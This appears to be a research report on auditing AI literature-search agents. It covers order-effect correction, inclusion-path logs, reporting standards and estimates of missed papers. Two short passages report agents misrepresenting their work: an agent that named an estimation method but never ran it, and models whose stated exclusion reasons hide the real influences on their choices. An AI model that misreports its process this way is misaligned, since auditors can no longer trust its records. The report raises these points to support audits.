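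Good predictions reduce the noise because they leave less to correct. If the model had predicted +0.8 and −0.8, the two possible estimates would be +0.125 and −0.5.

Xiao and colleagues also use *shrinkage*, which moves the estimate part of the way back to the average prediction. With a shrinkage factor of 0.5, the two values in the original example become 0.3125 and −1.25, half as far from the truth. They also raise any value below −1 to −1 and lower any value above 1 to 1. They call the whole method Causal Evidence Selection Correction, or CESS.

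With shrinkage, the estimate is no longer guaranteed to be right on average. With a factor of 0.5, half of any error in the average prediction stays in the result. Shrinkage reduces noise from the documents read but adds bias from the model's predictions, so it makes sense when the agent has read only a few documents.

### Tests on medical reviews and a public agent

Xiao and colleagues first tested CESS on 200 questions from MS2, a dataset built from medical systematic reviews. Each question had a pool of about 16 studies, for a total of 3,169. Each study's score showed whether it reported an increase or a decrease in the outcome. Two language models, Qwen2.5-32B and OLMo3-7B, searched each pool for four rounds, once in the original order, once with the supporting studies first and once with the opposing studies first.

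The second test ran Open Deep Research, a publicly available agent, on 36 debatable claims from the PERSPECTRUM dataset. For each claim, the agent ran three times with the supporting documents first and three times with the opposing documents first, for a total of 216 runs. The main results use the first two documents from each run. In the table, the error is the estimate's average distance from the pool average, and the order effect is the average change in the estimate when the opposing documents come first instead.

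| Estimate | Medical reviews: error | Medical reviews: order effect | Public agent: error | Public agent: order effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of documents read | 0.174 | 0.245 | 0.573 | 0.585 |
| Correction without shrinkage | 0.189 | 0.263 | 0.305 | 0.149 |
| Prediction only | 0.257 | 0 | 0.240 | 0 |
| CESS | 0.158 | 0.148 | 0.229 | 0.075 |

Compared with the average of the documents read, CESS reduced the error by 9.2 percent on the medical questions and by 60.1 percent for the public agent. It reduced the order effect by 39.4 and 87.2 percent, respectively. On the medical questions, the correction without shrinkage was slightly less accurate than no correction, which is consistent with the two-document example.

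The public-agent test also shows directly that early results affect later steps. Each pair of runs began with the same query and random draws and differed only in the order of the documents. By the fourth round, the two runs had written different queries in 64 percent of the pairs and had read a different sequence of documents in 75 percent.

### How much of the gain comes from the correction

Most of the improvement for the public agent came from the predictions. The model that predicted every document's score and ignored the search reduced the error from 0.573 to 0.240, which is about 97 percent of the full reduction to 0.229. The search log therefore added little to the estimate of the pool average. The model also had no order effect, because it didn't use the order of the documents.

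The correction did help in longer searches. Xiao and colleagues compared CESS with a simpler method that averages the documents read and shrinks that average toward the prediction. After two documents, they found no clear difference in order effect at the same error. After four, CESS had an error 0.046 lower at the same order effect.

CESS did less well in a separate test on the same claims with searches of up to ten rounds. A simple alternative took the average of the documents read and moved it three quarters of the way toward the typical result for other claims. Its error was 0.243, compared with 0.310 for CESS and 0.411 for the uncorrected average. CESS also put 52 percent of its estimates in the wrong category (positive, neutral or negative), compared with 42 percent for the uncorrected average. In this test, CESS used a crude prediction, a single value for all the documents on a claim,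 and much of the error in that prediction carried over into its estimate.

In the same test, Xiao and colleagues repeated the calculation without the selection probabilities. The error hardly changed, going from 0.310 to 0.307, but the order effect rose from 0.161 to 0.435. The probabilities therefore made the estimate much less dependent on the order without making it more accurate.

In 10 of 28 combinations of dataset, model and search length, CESS had a smaller order effect than simple shrinkage at equal accuracy, and it was never clearly worse. But at an equal order effect, simple shrinkage was more accurate in 10 combinations and CESS in 3. The other comparisons showed no clear difference.

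The orders in these tests were also artificial, since no ordinary search engine puts every supporting paper ahead of every opposing one. Ranking by citations can favor supporting papers, as it would for the stroke trials, but less completely. The 87.2 percent reduction therefore comes from an extreme case, and the benefit in a normal search would probably be smaller.

The method also needs a pool of papers that someone has already listed. If the pool were the 500 papers that Elicit retrieved for each question in Lau and Golder's test, CESS could help estimate the findings of the unread ones, but the estimate would not cover the 91 papers in the original reviews that Elicit did not retrieve. For a pool of 16 studies, reading them all would be simpler and more accurate.

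Another obstacle is that ordinary agents don't choose papers at random with known probabilities, so their logs can't include those probabilities. For the public agent, the researchers replaced the search tool with one that drew documents this way, with a probability of at least about 1 percent for every document.

### Why a corrected estimate cannot measure the effect of a search method

An auditor may also want to know how much a particular way of searching changed the conclusion. A corrected estimate can't show this, because the correction is meant to remove that effect.

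In the two-document example, suppose a second search tool reverses the ranking, so the agent picks the first document with probability 0.2 and the second with probability 0.8. The average of what it reads is now −0.6 instead of +0.6, a change of 1.2. But the corrected estimates average to 0 with either tool, so comparing those averages would wrongly suggest that the ranking had no effect.

Xiao and colleagues prove in general that if an estimate recovers the pool average under every search method, the expected difference between its values for any two methods is zero. The proof is one line of arithmetic, but the result is useful because readers could easily mistake a small difference between corrected estimates for evidence that the search was fair.

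Measuring the effect requires running the search in different ways. The researchers did this for 200 medical questions with the same two models. The agent either chose its own documents or received random ones, and it either decided when to stop, on average after about five rounds, or always stopped after ten. The researchers ran each of the four combinations three times per question and model, for a total of 4,800 runs, and compared the averages of the documents read.

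They then checked whether the effects for each question were repeatable, on a scale where 1 means fully consistent measurements and values near 0 mean mostly noise. The effect of the agent's choice of documents scored 0.68 for one model and 0.69 for the other, while the effect of its stopping decisions scored only 0.10 for both. Stopping early leaves a smaller sample, but in this test it seldom shifted a question's result consistently in one direction. The pools were small and the agents still read about five documents, so early stopping could matter more in a large literature.

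The differences between corrected estimates were a poor substitute for these direct measurements. Their rank correlation with the effect of document choice was 0.27 for OLMo3-7B and 0.24 for Qwen2.5-32B. These correlations are above zero, probably in part because shrinkage leaves some influence of the search in the estimates.

### Exploring several hypotheses before committing

An agent can keep several lines of search open from the start instead of correcting a one-sided search afterward. In *Explore Before Committing*, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that research agents working on difficult questions often go wrong early, when they follow one of several plausible directions before gathering enough evidence to compare them. Their later searches then tend to reinforce that direction. In successful runs, agents more often turned a vague search into a check of specific candidates, and changed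 direction when the evidence for the current one was weak.

Their system, HypoSearch, does both. It writes several hypotheses, explores each in a separate search of limited length, and compares the evidence before committing to one. For the insomnia question, one search might look for trials in which telephone therapy worked, another for trials in which it did no better than usual care, and a third for harms or high dropout rates.

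HypoSearch outperformed both a single search and standard methods of parallel search on four benchmarks with three models. On the BC-small benchmark, it raised Qwen3.5-122B's score from 46.7 to 60.0 and used fewer tool calls than five independent searches. *Dossier* (Chabra, Ziems and colleagues, 2026) also replaces one long search with parallel branches, because early retrieval failures otherwise carry over into every later step.

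These benchmarks measure whether agents find a correct answer, so they don't show whether branching gives a more representative set of papers. Branching probably helps only if the branches lead to different parts of the literature. In the *ScholarCatalyst* test, an agent's later queries to the same retriever mostly stayed close to the first one, and branches that differ only in wording could have the same problem.

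Instructing the model is an alternative that takes fewer resources, but its effects vary. Xiao and Yu told six models to search for evidence against their leading hypothesis after a user had suggested a wrong answer. Accuracy rose by 23 to 40 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Sol, Qwen3-Next and GLM-5. It hardly changed for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which the suggestion had not misled. It fell by 10.5 points for MiniMax M2.5, even though that model opened more of the opposing evidence than before.

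Forcing an agent to read more also has limits. Li and Zhao required their agent to look inside at least one unread paper after each search before it could search again or answer. It made 27 percent more attempts to read papers, but the number of questions for which it tried to read the right one rose only from 191 to 199. With the requirement, 60 wrong answers became right and 60 right answers became wrong, so overall accuracy stayed at 24.6 percent.

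## Recording why each paper was included or excluded

When a paper is missing from an agent's report, a reader usually can't tell whether the agent never saw it, couldn't open it or rejected it. Human reviewers have long published part of this information. An agent could publish more, because every step it takes already passes through software that can record it.

### What reviewers already report

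In the PRISMA 2020 flow diagram, reviewers give the number of records or full texts at each step from the search to the final selection. If software excluded some records, they count these separately from the ones people excluded.

Reviewers give reasons only for the full texts they excluded, and they cite only those that came close to meeting the criteria. The other excluded records appear only in totals. The diagram may show that 4,000 records were excluded at the abstract stage, but a reader can't find out whether a particular trial was among them.

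PRISMA-S, a 2021 extension of PRISMA, covers the search itself. Librarians and methodologists developed it, according to UBC Wiki's *PRISMA-S & AI (Artificial Intelligence)*. Under its 16 items, reviewers name every database and the platform they searched it on, copy each search string exactly as they ran it, and report filters, search dates and the number of records from each source.

The exact search string used for each database matters because databases accept different syntax. For *Beyond Passing Tests*, a review of ways to improve AI-written code, Kadam (2026) had to adapt one search to each database. OpenAlex does not support wildcards such as `readab*`, so Kadam spelled out the words. For arXiv, Kadam removed the asterisks and split the query into several smaller ones. These reported 672 hits but produced 607 records, presumably because their results overlapped. A reader with only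 the original string could not reconstruct the searches Kadam ran.

### What current guidance adds for AI

The main guidance on AI in systematic reviews is RAISE (Responsible AI use in Evidence Synthesis). It began as one paper in 2024 and now consists of three, which cover recommendations for practice, building and evaluating tools, and choosing and using them. UBC Wiki dates the third version to March 13, 2026.

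Flemyng (2025) applies RAISE to authors who publish with Cochrane and three similar organizations. These authors must declare any AI that makes or suggests a judgment, such as whether a study is eligible. They report the tool's name and version, the date, the steps it affected, the evidence that it suits their review, any interest they have in the tool, and its limitations. Where practical, they also publish the prompts and outputs and describe how they checked them.

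Thomas and Hair's slides, *Introducing Responsible AI use in evidence SynthEsis (RAISE)*, contain a newer disclosure template that also covers the degree of human oversight, including any steps taken to override the AI. Thomas and Hair note that the field has not agreed on how accurate a tool must be. For comparison, Flemyng cites an estimated 13 percent risk that a person working alone will wrongly exclude a relevant study when screening abstracts.

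In *Transparent Reporting of AI in Systematic Literature Reviews*, Holst (2025) proposes a more detailed checklist called PRISMA-trAIce. Holst counts 14 items, though the published table lists 17. Researchers who use it report their full prompts and model settings, how many people checked the output, what share they checked and how they settled disagreements. Its flow diagram has separate boxes for papers excluded by AI and papers excluded by people.

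Despite its name, PRISMA-trAIce is not an official PRISMA checklist. In a letter titled *PRISMA-trAIce* (Moher, 2026), five members of the group that oversees PRISMA decline to endorse it because its developers did not follow the group's process for extensions and gave very little information about how they chose the items. They agree that PRISMA 2020 needs guidance on AI tools and say an official version will follow soon. Holst had described the checklist as a proposal for others to refine, so the dispute is mostly about the name and the process. Authors can still use it as a list of things to report.

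### What an agent's report can supply

*ReviewPilot* (Xue, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) points out that the deep research tools of ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity do not show which papers they excluded or why. Specialized products do better. For example, Elicit's systematic-review mode now provides exclusion reasons, supporting quotes and a PRISMA flow diagram.

| What reviewers report | Can an agent's report supply it? |
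|---|---|
| Name of the tool, date and purpose | Yes, though the provider may not disclose the exact model version |
| Source of each finding | Usually, through its citations |
| Exact query sent to each database | Only if the search tool reveals it |
| Number of records found | Yes for a keyword search; a ranked search may have no natural total |
| Number screened, and number excluded by AI and by people | Only if the agent logs its decisions |
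| Full texts it could not get | Only if the agent logs failed attempts |
| Reasons for excluding full texts | Only if the agent logs them |
| Evidence that the tool suits the question | No, this requires a separate test |

Even when an agent logs everything, the number of records found by an embedding search is hard to interpret, because the search has no natural end and stops at a set limit. An agent that reports 500 records from such a search should also report that 500 was the limit.

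The guidance also doesn't specifically require reporting several facts that matter for an agent: the rank of each result, which results the agent never opened, whether it had a library login, and why it stopped. Human reviewers have less need to report these because they normally screen everything their searches return.

### The fields of an inclusion-path log

An inclusion-path log records what happened to each document at every step. For each search, it lists the name of the index, its version or snapshot if it has one, and the date and time. The date alone would help explain some differences between runs. For example, OpenAlex lost many Elsevier abstracts in November 2024, so the same query could return different papers in October and December of that year.

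The log also contains the exact query, including filters and the number of results requested. If the search tool rewrites the query and returns the new version, the log should keep both. When an agent bases a query on an earlier result, it should record which result, so that an auditor can see where the search narrowed.

Login state means whether the agent had access to subscriptions, and through which institution. Recording it doesn't require storing a password. In the Spanish plume test, this setting greatly changed how many articles the agents found, and readers couldn't have seen the difference from a list of references.

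The log lists every result with its rank, including those the agent did not open. Without this record, a paper ranked 45th looks the same as one missing from the index. A model usually receives a whole page of results, so the software can't determine which ones the model considered. It can record the text the model received for each result and whether the model opened the document. Ranks are not selection probabilities, so an ordinary log doesn't permit the probability-based correction described earlier.

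When the agent fails to open a document, the log should include the cause, because the remedy depends on it. A paywall requires a subscription, a temporary server error requires another attempt, and a firewall may require a person with a browser. Web servers return a code with each response, such as 403 for a refusal or 404 for a missing page, but some sites return the code for success with a page that contains only a login form or a CAPTCHA. Keeping the start of the page lets an auditor recognize these cases.

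For each screening decision, the log should record the verdict, the criterion behind it, the supporting passage, the model version, the prompt, and whether the model had the title, the abstract or the full text. "Undecided" must be a possible verdict, or an agent may count a paper it couldn't open as rejected. Models can also decline to classify a record. Kadam's screening model did this with some records, which went on to the next stage unscreened.

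The log ends with the reason the run stopped, such as a spending limit, an error or the model's judgment that it had enough evidence, and a list of any planned queries that the agent did not send.

Finally, the log links each claim in the report to a document and a passage. These links also show which included papers the report never uses. In the Spanish plume test, checking for unused papers would have revealed the important articles that Codex had but did not cite.

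### Three papers in an example log

Suppose an agent is looking for trials of telephone therapy for adults with insomnia. The criteria require a randomized trial, adult participants, therapy by telephone and a measure of sleep. An excerpt from its log might look like this:

| Field | Paper A: included | Paper B: blocked | Paper C: screened out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index | OpenAlex, live version | OpenAlex, live version | PubMed, live version |
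| Date and time | December 1, 2026, 14:02 | December 1, 2026, 14:02 | December 1, 2026, 14:05 |
| Query | `insomnia AND telephone AND therapy` | `insomnia AND telephone AND therapy` | `insomnia AND phone AND counseling` |
| Login | None | None | None |
| Rank | 4th of 50 | 31st of 50 | 12th of 50 |
| Text the model had | Full text | Abstract | Abstract |
| Access failure | None | Publisher refused the request (403); no open copy found | None |
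| Decision | Include | Undecided | Exclude |
| Criterion and evidence | Meets all four | Abstract does not mention a measure of sleep | Adults only: "aged 13 to 17" |
| Model and prompt | Model X, version 2; prompt 3 | Model X, version 2; prompt 3 | Model X, version 2; prompt 3 |
| Claim it supports | Sentence 12, from page 6 | None | None |

Two more entries apply to the whole run. The agent stopped because it reached its limit of 20 searches, and it had two planned queries left.

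A program can fill in a flow diagram by counting the rows of such a log. Suppose the searches returned 300 different records and the agent read 180 of the abstracts. It rejected 150 of those papers and tried to open the other 30. It failed to open 6, rejected 10 of the remaining 24 and included 14.

The standard diagram has no obvious place for the 120 records whose abstracts the agent never read. They fit best under "other reasons" in the box for records removed before screening, with a note explaining what happened. If the agent reported them as screened, it would appear to have rejected 120 papers it never assessed.

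### Storing the log in a standard format

In 2013, the World Wide Web Consortium, which develops technical standards for the web, published PROV, a general format for such histories. PROV has three basic elements, connected by standard relations. An *entity* is a thing, such as a document or a decision. An *activity* is something that happens over a period of time, such as a search. An *agent* is whoever or whatever is responsible for an activity, including people, companies and AI systems.

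| Part of the log | PROV equivalent |
|---|---|
| Index version, query, document, criteria, decision, claim | Entities |
| Search, download attempt, screening | Activities, with start and end times |
| Model, company, human reviewer | Agents |
| A result the agent opened | A `used` link from the activity that read it |
| A result the agent did not open | A member of the result list (`hadMember`) that no later activity used |
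| Source of a claim | `wasDerivedFrom` |
| Reason for stopping | `wasEndedBy` |
| Rank, login state, cause of an access failure | No standard term, so the log adds its own attributes |

In PROV's text notation, the rejection of Paper C would look roughly like this:

```
entity(ex:paperC_abstract)
entity(ex:criteria)
agent(ex:model_X)
activity(ex:screening_57, 2026-12-01T14:06:10, 2026-12-01T14:06:13)
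used(ex:screening_57, ex:paperC_abstract, -)
used(ex:screening_57, ex:criteria, -)
wasAssociatedWith(ex:screening_57, ex:model_X, -)
entity(ex:decision_57, [ex:verdict="exclude", ex:criterion="adults only"])
wasGeneratedBy(ex:decision_57, ex:screening_57, -)
```

A standard format lets one program trace a claim back to its query in logs from different agents. But PROV does not standardize the added attributes. If one log has "paywall" and another has "no subscription," a program can't count the two together without an agreed list of causes.

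### ReviewPilot

ReviewPilot, which Xue and colleagues released in October 2026, keeps many of these records. It searches PubMed, arXiv and OpenAlex and saves the query it ran on each, along with the settings, counts and errors. It also records why it removed each duplicate.

During screening, a model rates each paper on a five-step scale from "definitely exclude" to "definitely include" and writes one sentence naming the rule that decided the rating. Only papers in the two "exclude" categories drop out, so a paper stays in if the model is uncertain or the call to the model fails. The model must also quote from the title or abstract. If the software can't find the quote or match the rule, it flags the exclusion for a person to check, but the paper stays excluded until then.

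ReviewPilot then tries several sources for each full text and reports whether it succeeded. When it extracts a value from a paper, it stores a supporting quote and the page number. A researcher can reverse a decision but must give a reason, and the original decision stays in the history.

Xue and colleagues ran ReviewPilot on two topics, both about uses of language models.

| | Human–computer interaction | Biomedicine |
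|---|---|---|
| Records found | 2,241 | 3,000 |
| Full texts sought | 980 | 1,705 |
| Not retrieved | 153 (16%) | 336 (20%) |
| Retrieved but not extracted | 0 | 7 |
| Excluded after assessing the full text | 75 | 21 |
| Included | 752 | 1,341 |

The saved search settings help explain the 3,000 records in the first row. ReviewPilot took at most 1,000 results from each database, and the biomedical search reached that limit in all three. More records may therefore have matched the search, but a reader couldn't tell that from the diagram alone.

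In biomedicine, ReviewPilot lost 16 times as many papers by failing to get them as by rejecting their full text. Xue and colleagues don't break down these failures by whether a paper required a subscription, so readers can't tell how much a library login would have helped.

Recording a reason for each exclusion doesn't prevent wrong exclusions. Xue and colleagues also tested the screening on 5,614 records about infectious diseases, of which experts had included 854. They do not report the share of those 854 that ReviewPilot kept, but one can calculate it from two figures they do report. Let R be that share and S the share of ineligible records that ReviewPilot correctly excluded. With GPT-6 Luna as the model, the average of R and S was 0.861, and ReviewPilot kept 27.4 percent of all records:

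- (R + S) / 2 = 0.861
- 854 × R + 4,760 × (1 − S) = 0.274 × 5,614

Solving these gives R = 0.89 and S = 0.84, so ReviewPilot wrongly excluded about 97 eligible papers. The same calculation for a single plain prompt gives about 77 wrongly excluded papers, but that prompt also kept more ineligible records. ReviewPilot's developers had tuned it on these records, so it may do worse on new ones. ReviewPilot's advantage is that someone can look up the 97 papers and read the reason for each exclusion.

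The links from values to passages had a clearer benefit. Of the fields that had an expert answer, ReviewPilot extracted a matching value and gave a quote that was really in the paper for 71 percent, compared with 53 percent for the single prompt. The accuracy of the values alone was nearly the same, at 0.79 and 0.77 on a measure that combines precision and recall, so the improvement was mostly in how easily a person could check them. A quote that appears in the paper may still not support the value, and Xue and colleagues leave that judgment to a human reader.

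### Kadam's account of 687 missing reports

Kadam's review explains its access failures in detail, so a reader can see how many reports were excluded because their full text was unavailable. Claude Opus 5.5 screened the titles and abstracts, and Kadam then sought the full text of 1,777 reports. Kadam could not retrieve 687 of them (39 percent) and excluded them all rather than judge any by its abstract. The final review includes 628 studies.

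Kadam looked up the missing reports in Unpaywall, a database of free copies of papers.

| Unpaywall status | Missing reports |
|---|---|
| No open copy | 305 |
| Open copy, with only a link to a web page | 154 |
| Open copy, with a link to a PDF | 90 |
| None of these | 138 |

IEEE published 172 of the 305 reports without an open copy, and Springer published 62. A subscription to those two publishers might have recovered about a third of all the missing reports. Another 244 had an open copy that Kadam's software failed to get, and Kadam notes that someone could still retrieve these by hand. A flow diagram would show only the total of 687, so a reader could easily blame paywalls for all of them.

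The missing reports also differed in type from the included ones. Preprints and repository deposits made up 14 percent of the missing reports, while preprints made up 59 percent of the included studies. Limited access therefore shifted the review away from conference papers and journal articles.

This shift may not have changed the main results. When Kadam counted only the peer-reviewed studies, 74.8 percent of the techniques improved the quality they targeted, compared with 76.1 percent across all the studies. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because peer-reviewed papers that are free to read may differ from those that are not.

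The review also documents how people checked the AI. An engineer who did not know the model's decisions screened a sample of 322 records and included 53, two of which the model had excluded. Kadam reports reviewing all of the model's title and abstract decisions and overturning none. Kadam and the engineer may have discussed those two papers and agreed with the model. But someone reviewing thousands of decisions already made may also tend to accept them, so an independent check of a sample is better evidence than a statement that a person reviewed everything.

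Kadam's method for linking claims to sources is worth copying. For every number the review attributes to a particular paper, a script downloads the source, confirms that a quote containing the number appears there, and logs the quote's location. Kadam plans to release the queries, prompts and decisions, which would let others repeat these checks.

### Search tools that hide their candidates

An agent can log only what its search tool returns. If the tool hides its queries or results, as in the tests of Elicit and the chatbots described earlier, many of the fields above will be empty.

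Developers can avoid much of this problem by connecting the agent directly to databases such as PubMed and OpenAlex, which return a list of results that the agent can save. The ranking method may remain secret, but the log will at least contain the ranked results.

This solution can reduce coverage, because it leaves out sources such as Google Scholar that limit automated use. A team may reasonably choose a less transparent tool that finds more papers, but it should then mark the hidden fields in the log as "not disclosed," so that nobody takes an empty field to mean that no candidates were rejected.

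RAISE also calls on developers to publish how their tools work and how they tested them. That would help users choose a tool, but it would not give them the candidate papers from a particular search.

### Searches that nobody can repeat

Indexes, websites and commercial models all change, and a log can't prevent that, so the same search may produce a different set of papers later, as it did in Kudelka's audit.

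If the log contains the lists of results and the text that the model read, an auditor can still check the original run even when the search engine no longer returns the same results. The auditor can apply the same criteria to the same papers and compare the decisions, or rerun only the screening with a newer model.

If copyright prevents a team from sharing full texts, the log can store a hash of each paper's text. A hash is a short code calculated from the text, and it changes if the text changes. An auditor with a subscription can download the paper, calculate its hash, and compare it with the one in the log. Publishers often stamp PDFs with the date or the library's name, so the hash should cover only the article's text.

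### The size of a log

An ordinary laptop can easily store both the decisions and the text of the papers. At one byte per character and a generous 2,000 characters per record, a log of the 3,000 records in ReviewPilot's biomedical run would take about 6 megabytes. ReviewPilot sends the model at most 400,000 characters per paper, so the text of the 1,362 papers it assessed would take at most about 545 megabytes.

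Nobody will read thousands of log entries, but because the fields are structured, an auditor can filter them, for example to list every paper that ranked in the top 20 but that the agent never opened. Free-form transcripts are much harder to search this way. An auditor can also check a random sample of the exclusions. The log contains only papers that some query returned, so estimating how many the queries missed requires other methods.

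### Stated reasons that may not be the real ones

A model's explanation for rejecting a paper may not describe what influenced the decision. In the prestige experiment, a strong instruction to ignore prestige reduced mentions of it much more than it reduced its effect on the models' choices. A log of plausible reasons could therefore make a biased search look careful.

Some entries do not depend on the model's explanation of its decisions. The search software records the rank, the query and the failed download, and a program can check whether a quoted passage exists. An auditor can also check whether the stated criterion applies to the paper. If Paper C's participants were 13 to 17 years old, the exclusion was correct regardless of why the model made it.

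An auditor can also use the saved inputs to test the recorded reason, by giving the model the same record without the journal, authors and citation count and checking whether the verdict changes. Models vary somewhat between runs, so the auditor should run both versions several times. If the model usually accepts the paper with those details visible and usually rejects it with them hidden, they influenced the decision, even if the log lists only the inclusion criteria.

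## Estimating what a search missed

An inclusion-path log covers only the papers that the queries returned. An auditor can estimate how many relevant papers the queries missed by checking whether the search finds papers already known to be relevant, comparing the results of independent searches, or changing part of the search and seeing which new papers appear.

### Known-item checks

In a known-item check, the auditor sets aside some papers known to be relevant, runs the search without using them, and counts how many the search finds. If it finds 18 of 20, its estimated recall is 90 percent.

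Lagisz and colleagues give a procedure for this. Before writing the search string, reviewers collect the known papers from sources other than the databases they plan to search, such as older reviews and experts' recommendations. They then look up each paper in the database by DOI, and by title if that fails, so that a wrong identifier isn't mistaken for a missing record.

The lookup separates papers the database lacks from papers the search string missed. Suppose the database holds 16 of 20 known papers and the search string finds 12 of those. The string needs better terms to catch the other four. The four papers missing from the database suggest that the reviewers should search elsewhere too. With an agent's log, an auditor can also see whether the agent ranked each known paper too low, couldn't open it or rejected it.

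Small sets give imprecise estimates of recall. Finding 18 of 20 papers is compatible with a true recall anywhere from about 68 to 99 percent, while finding 180 of 200 narrows the range to about 85 to 94 percent. Lagisz and colleagues say that nobody has established the best size for a set.

An overall figure can also hide a gap in one part of the literature. In the Spanish plume test, the five AI tools together found all six articles from the *International Journal of Climatology* but none of the three from the *Journal of Geophysical Research: Atmospheres*. Al Kalbani and colleagues therefore recommend checking whether some publishers' journals are missing from the results.

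Few reviewers report such checks. Lagisz and colleagues found one check in a sample of 100 systematic reviews and one in a sample of 100 Cochrane protocols.

### When the known papers shaped the query

A known-item check overstates recall if the searcher used the known papers to write the query. Suppose a reviewer adds "sleep complaints" to a search string because a known insomnia trial uses that phrase. The search will now find that trial, but this is little evidence that it will find an unknown trial that refers to "nighttime wakefulness."

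Zhang and Chang (2026), in *Component Replacement in LLM Agents*, reviewed 348 studies that replace one decision-making part of an AI agent. Their expanded arXiv query found 145 of the 146 eligible arXiv studies they already knew. But they had chosen its search terms using studies they knew they had missed, so they state that the check is not an independent estimate of the search's recall.

Their other searches show how much a query can miss. The first arXiv query led to 134 of the included studies and the expanded one added 125, so the first query found at most 52 percent of the eligible studies on arXiv. A search of Scopus the next day led to another 65, or 19 percent of the final 348. The 99 percent figure covered only arXiv, so even an independent check of that kind could not have detected studies missed elsewhere.

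Reviewers can avoid the circularity by splitting the known papers at random, using one half to improve the query and the other only to test it. The test may still overestimate how much the search finds, because the papers people already know tend to be the easiest to find. A language model may also remember a famous paper from training and search for its title. Obscure papers and papers newer than the model's training data make a harder and fairer test.

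### Capture-recapture

Capture-recapture estimates the total number of relevant papers from the overlap between two searches. *Estimating Omissions From Searches* (Webster and Kemp, 2013) traces the method to Petersen, who used it in 1896 to estimate the number of fish migrating into a Danish fjord. Biologists catch some fish, mark them and release them. If a tenth of the next catch has marks, the first catch was probably about a tenth of all the fish.

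With papers, let the first search find *a* relevant papers and the second *b*, with *m* in both. The second search found a share m/a of the first one's papers. If the searches are independent, it should have found the same share of all N relevant papers:

b / N = m / a, so N = ab / m

If two searches find 50 and 40 papers, with 25 in common, the estimated total is 50 × 40 / 25 = 80. Together the searches found 65, so they missed about 15.

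Spoor, Airey and colleagues (1996) tried this on the journal *Diabetic Medicine* in *Use of the capture-recapture technique to evaluate the completeness of systematic literature searches*. They searched for randomized trials once through MEDLINE and once by going through the issues by hand. They estimated a total of 160 trials (confidence interval 158 to 164), which meant the two searches together had missed about two. The method suited this case because the searches missed trials for different reasons. The hand searchers overlooked articles, while MEDLINE had indexed some trials badly or had abstracts that did not describe the study design.

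### A worked example with a known total

The Spanish plume benchmark allows a rare comparison with a known total, 102 articles. Codex found 42 of them, ChatGPT Deep Research found 40, and all five tools together found 57. Al Kalbani and colleagues do not report the overlap between the first two, but those two cannot have found more than 57 different articles between them:

- smallest possible overlap = 42 + 40 − 57 = 25
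- largest possible estimate = 42 × 40 / 25 = 67

The estimate is therefore at least 35 articles too low. Two independent searches of these sizes would have shared only about 16 articles (42 × 40 / 102). An auditor relying on the estimate would conclude that the five tools had found at least 85 percent of the literature, when they had actually found 56 percent.

The two tools overlapped so much because they faced many of the same barriers. Suppose that 50 of 100 relevant papers are behind paywalls, and two agents without subscriptions each independently find 80 percent of the other 50. Each finds 40 papers and they share 32, so the estimated total is 40 × 40 / 32 = 50. The method correctly counts the papers the agents could reach but leaves out the 50 behind paywalls.

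The estimate is too low even when the barrier is partial. If each agent also found 20 percent of the paywalled papers, each would have 50 papers, with about 34 in common, and the estimate would be 74. Any feature that makes a paper easier for both searches to find, such as an abstract, English text or many citations, lowers the estimate in the same way. Spoor and colleagues note that the estimate can also be too high. This happens when one search does best where the other does worst, so they share few papers.

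Removing a shared barrier should improve the estimate. With a library login, Codex found 82 articles and Claude Code found 79. They had between 59 and 79 articles in common, which would put the estimate between 82 and 110. Even the low end is closer to 102 than any estimate from the two tools above.

### Capture-recapture in systematic reviews

Several teams have applied the method to finished reviews. *The capture–mark–recapture technique can be used as a stopping rule when searching* (Kastner, Straus and colleagues, 2009) examined a review of decision support for osteoporosis. The review's search of four databases found 1,246 potentially relevant articles, compared with an estimated total of 1,838. After full-text screening, 42 articles remained, compared with an estimated total of 49.

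The estimate can change greatly when reviewers add a database. *Capture-mark-recapture to estimate the number of missed articles for systematic reviews* (Stelfox, Foster and colleagues, 2013) examined a review of ways to measure the quality of trauma care.

| Databases searched | Articles found for full-text review | Estimated total (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| MEDLINE and Embase | 174 | 186 (180–194) |
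| MEDLINE, Embase and CINAHL | 186 | 236 (211–284) |

The third database, CINAHL, which covers nursing and related fields, brought the count to 186. That was exactly the total estimated from the first two databases, but the new estimate was 50 higher, and the intervals for the two estimates do not overlap. MEDLINE and Embase probably cover many of the same journals and so miss many of the same articles. For the 40 articles in the final review, the estimate rose only from 42 with two databases to 43 with three.

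With three or more searches, the estimate also depends on how the statistician models the overlap between them. *Regularization approaches in clinical biostatistics* describes two reviews that Rücker and colleagues analyzed with two models each. The models estimated 82 and 127 missing articles for one review, and 140 and 188 for the other.

None of these teams knew the true total, so their studies show how the estimates behave but not how accurate they are. If a capture-recapture estimate implies that many papers are missing, they probably are, unless the searches covered different parts of the literature. But an estimate that few are missing is weak evidence that the search is complete.

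### Estimating from repeated runs

A related formula, Chao1, estimates the total number of documents from how often each one turns up in repeated draws. The estimate is the number of different documents seen plus f₁²/(2f₂), where f₁ is the number seen exactly once and f₂ is the number seen exactly twice. If most documents have turned up only once, many more probably remain unseen.

*Apodex Discovery* (2026) gives an example from a task in which an AI agent had to estimate the size of several document collections. The agent had named an estimation method but never run it, and put one collection at about 100 documents. A repaired run drew 450 times and saw 391 different documents, 336 of them once and 51 twice:

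391 + 336² / (2 × 51) = about 1,498

An auditor could apply the same formula to the papers from repeated runs of a search agent. The result would mainly estimate how many more papers further runs might find. It would leave out papers the agent always misses, which seemed common in the test of chatbots on Cochrane reviews.

### Rules for when to stop screening

Reviewers can also use estimates of what is missing to decide when to stop searching. Stelfox and colleagues suggest searching until the reviewers have, for example, 80 percent of the estimated total. That rule would have ended the Spanish plume search with 57 of the 102 articles.

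Most research on stopping concerns the narrower problem of when reviewers can stop reading a fixed set of records that a program has ranked by likely relevance. Callaghan and Müller-Hansen (2020), in *Statistical stopping criteria for automated screening in systematic reviews*, simulated this kind of screening on 21 datasets that had already been screened, with a target of 95 percent recall.

| Stopping rule | Runs that missed the target | Average reading saved |
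|---|---|---|
| After 50 irrelevant records in a row | 39% | 41% |
| After reaching a total estimated from an initial sample | 40% | Most often none |
| Statistical test on a random sample of unread records | 3.3% | 15% |
| The same test applied to the ranked records | 1.0% | 17% |

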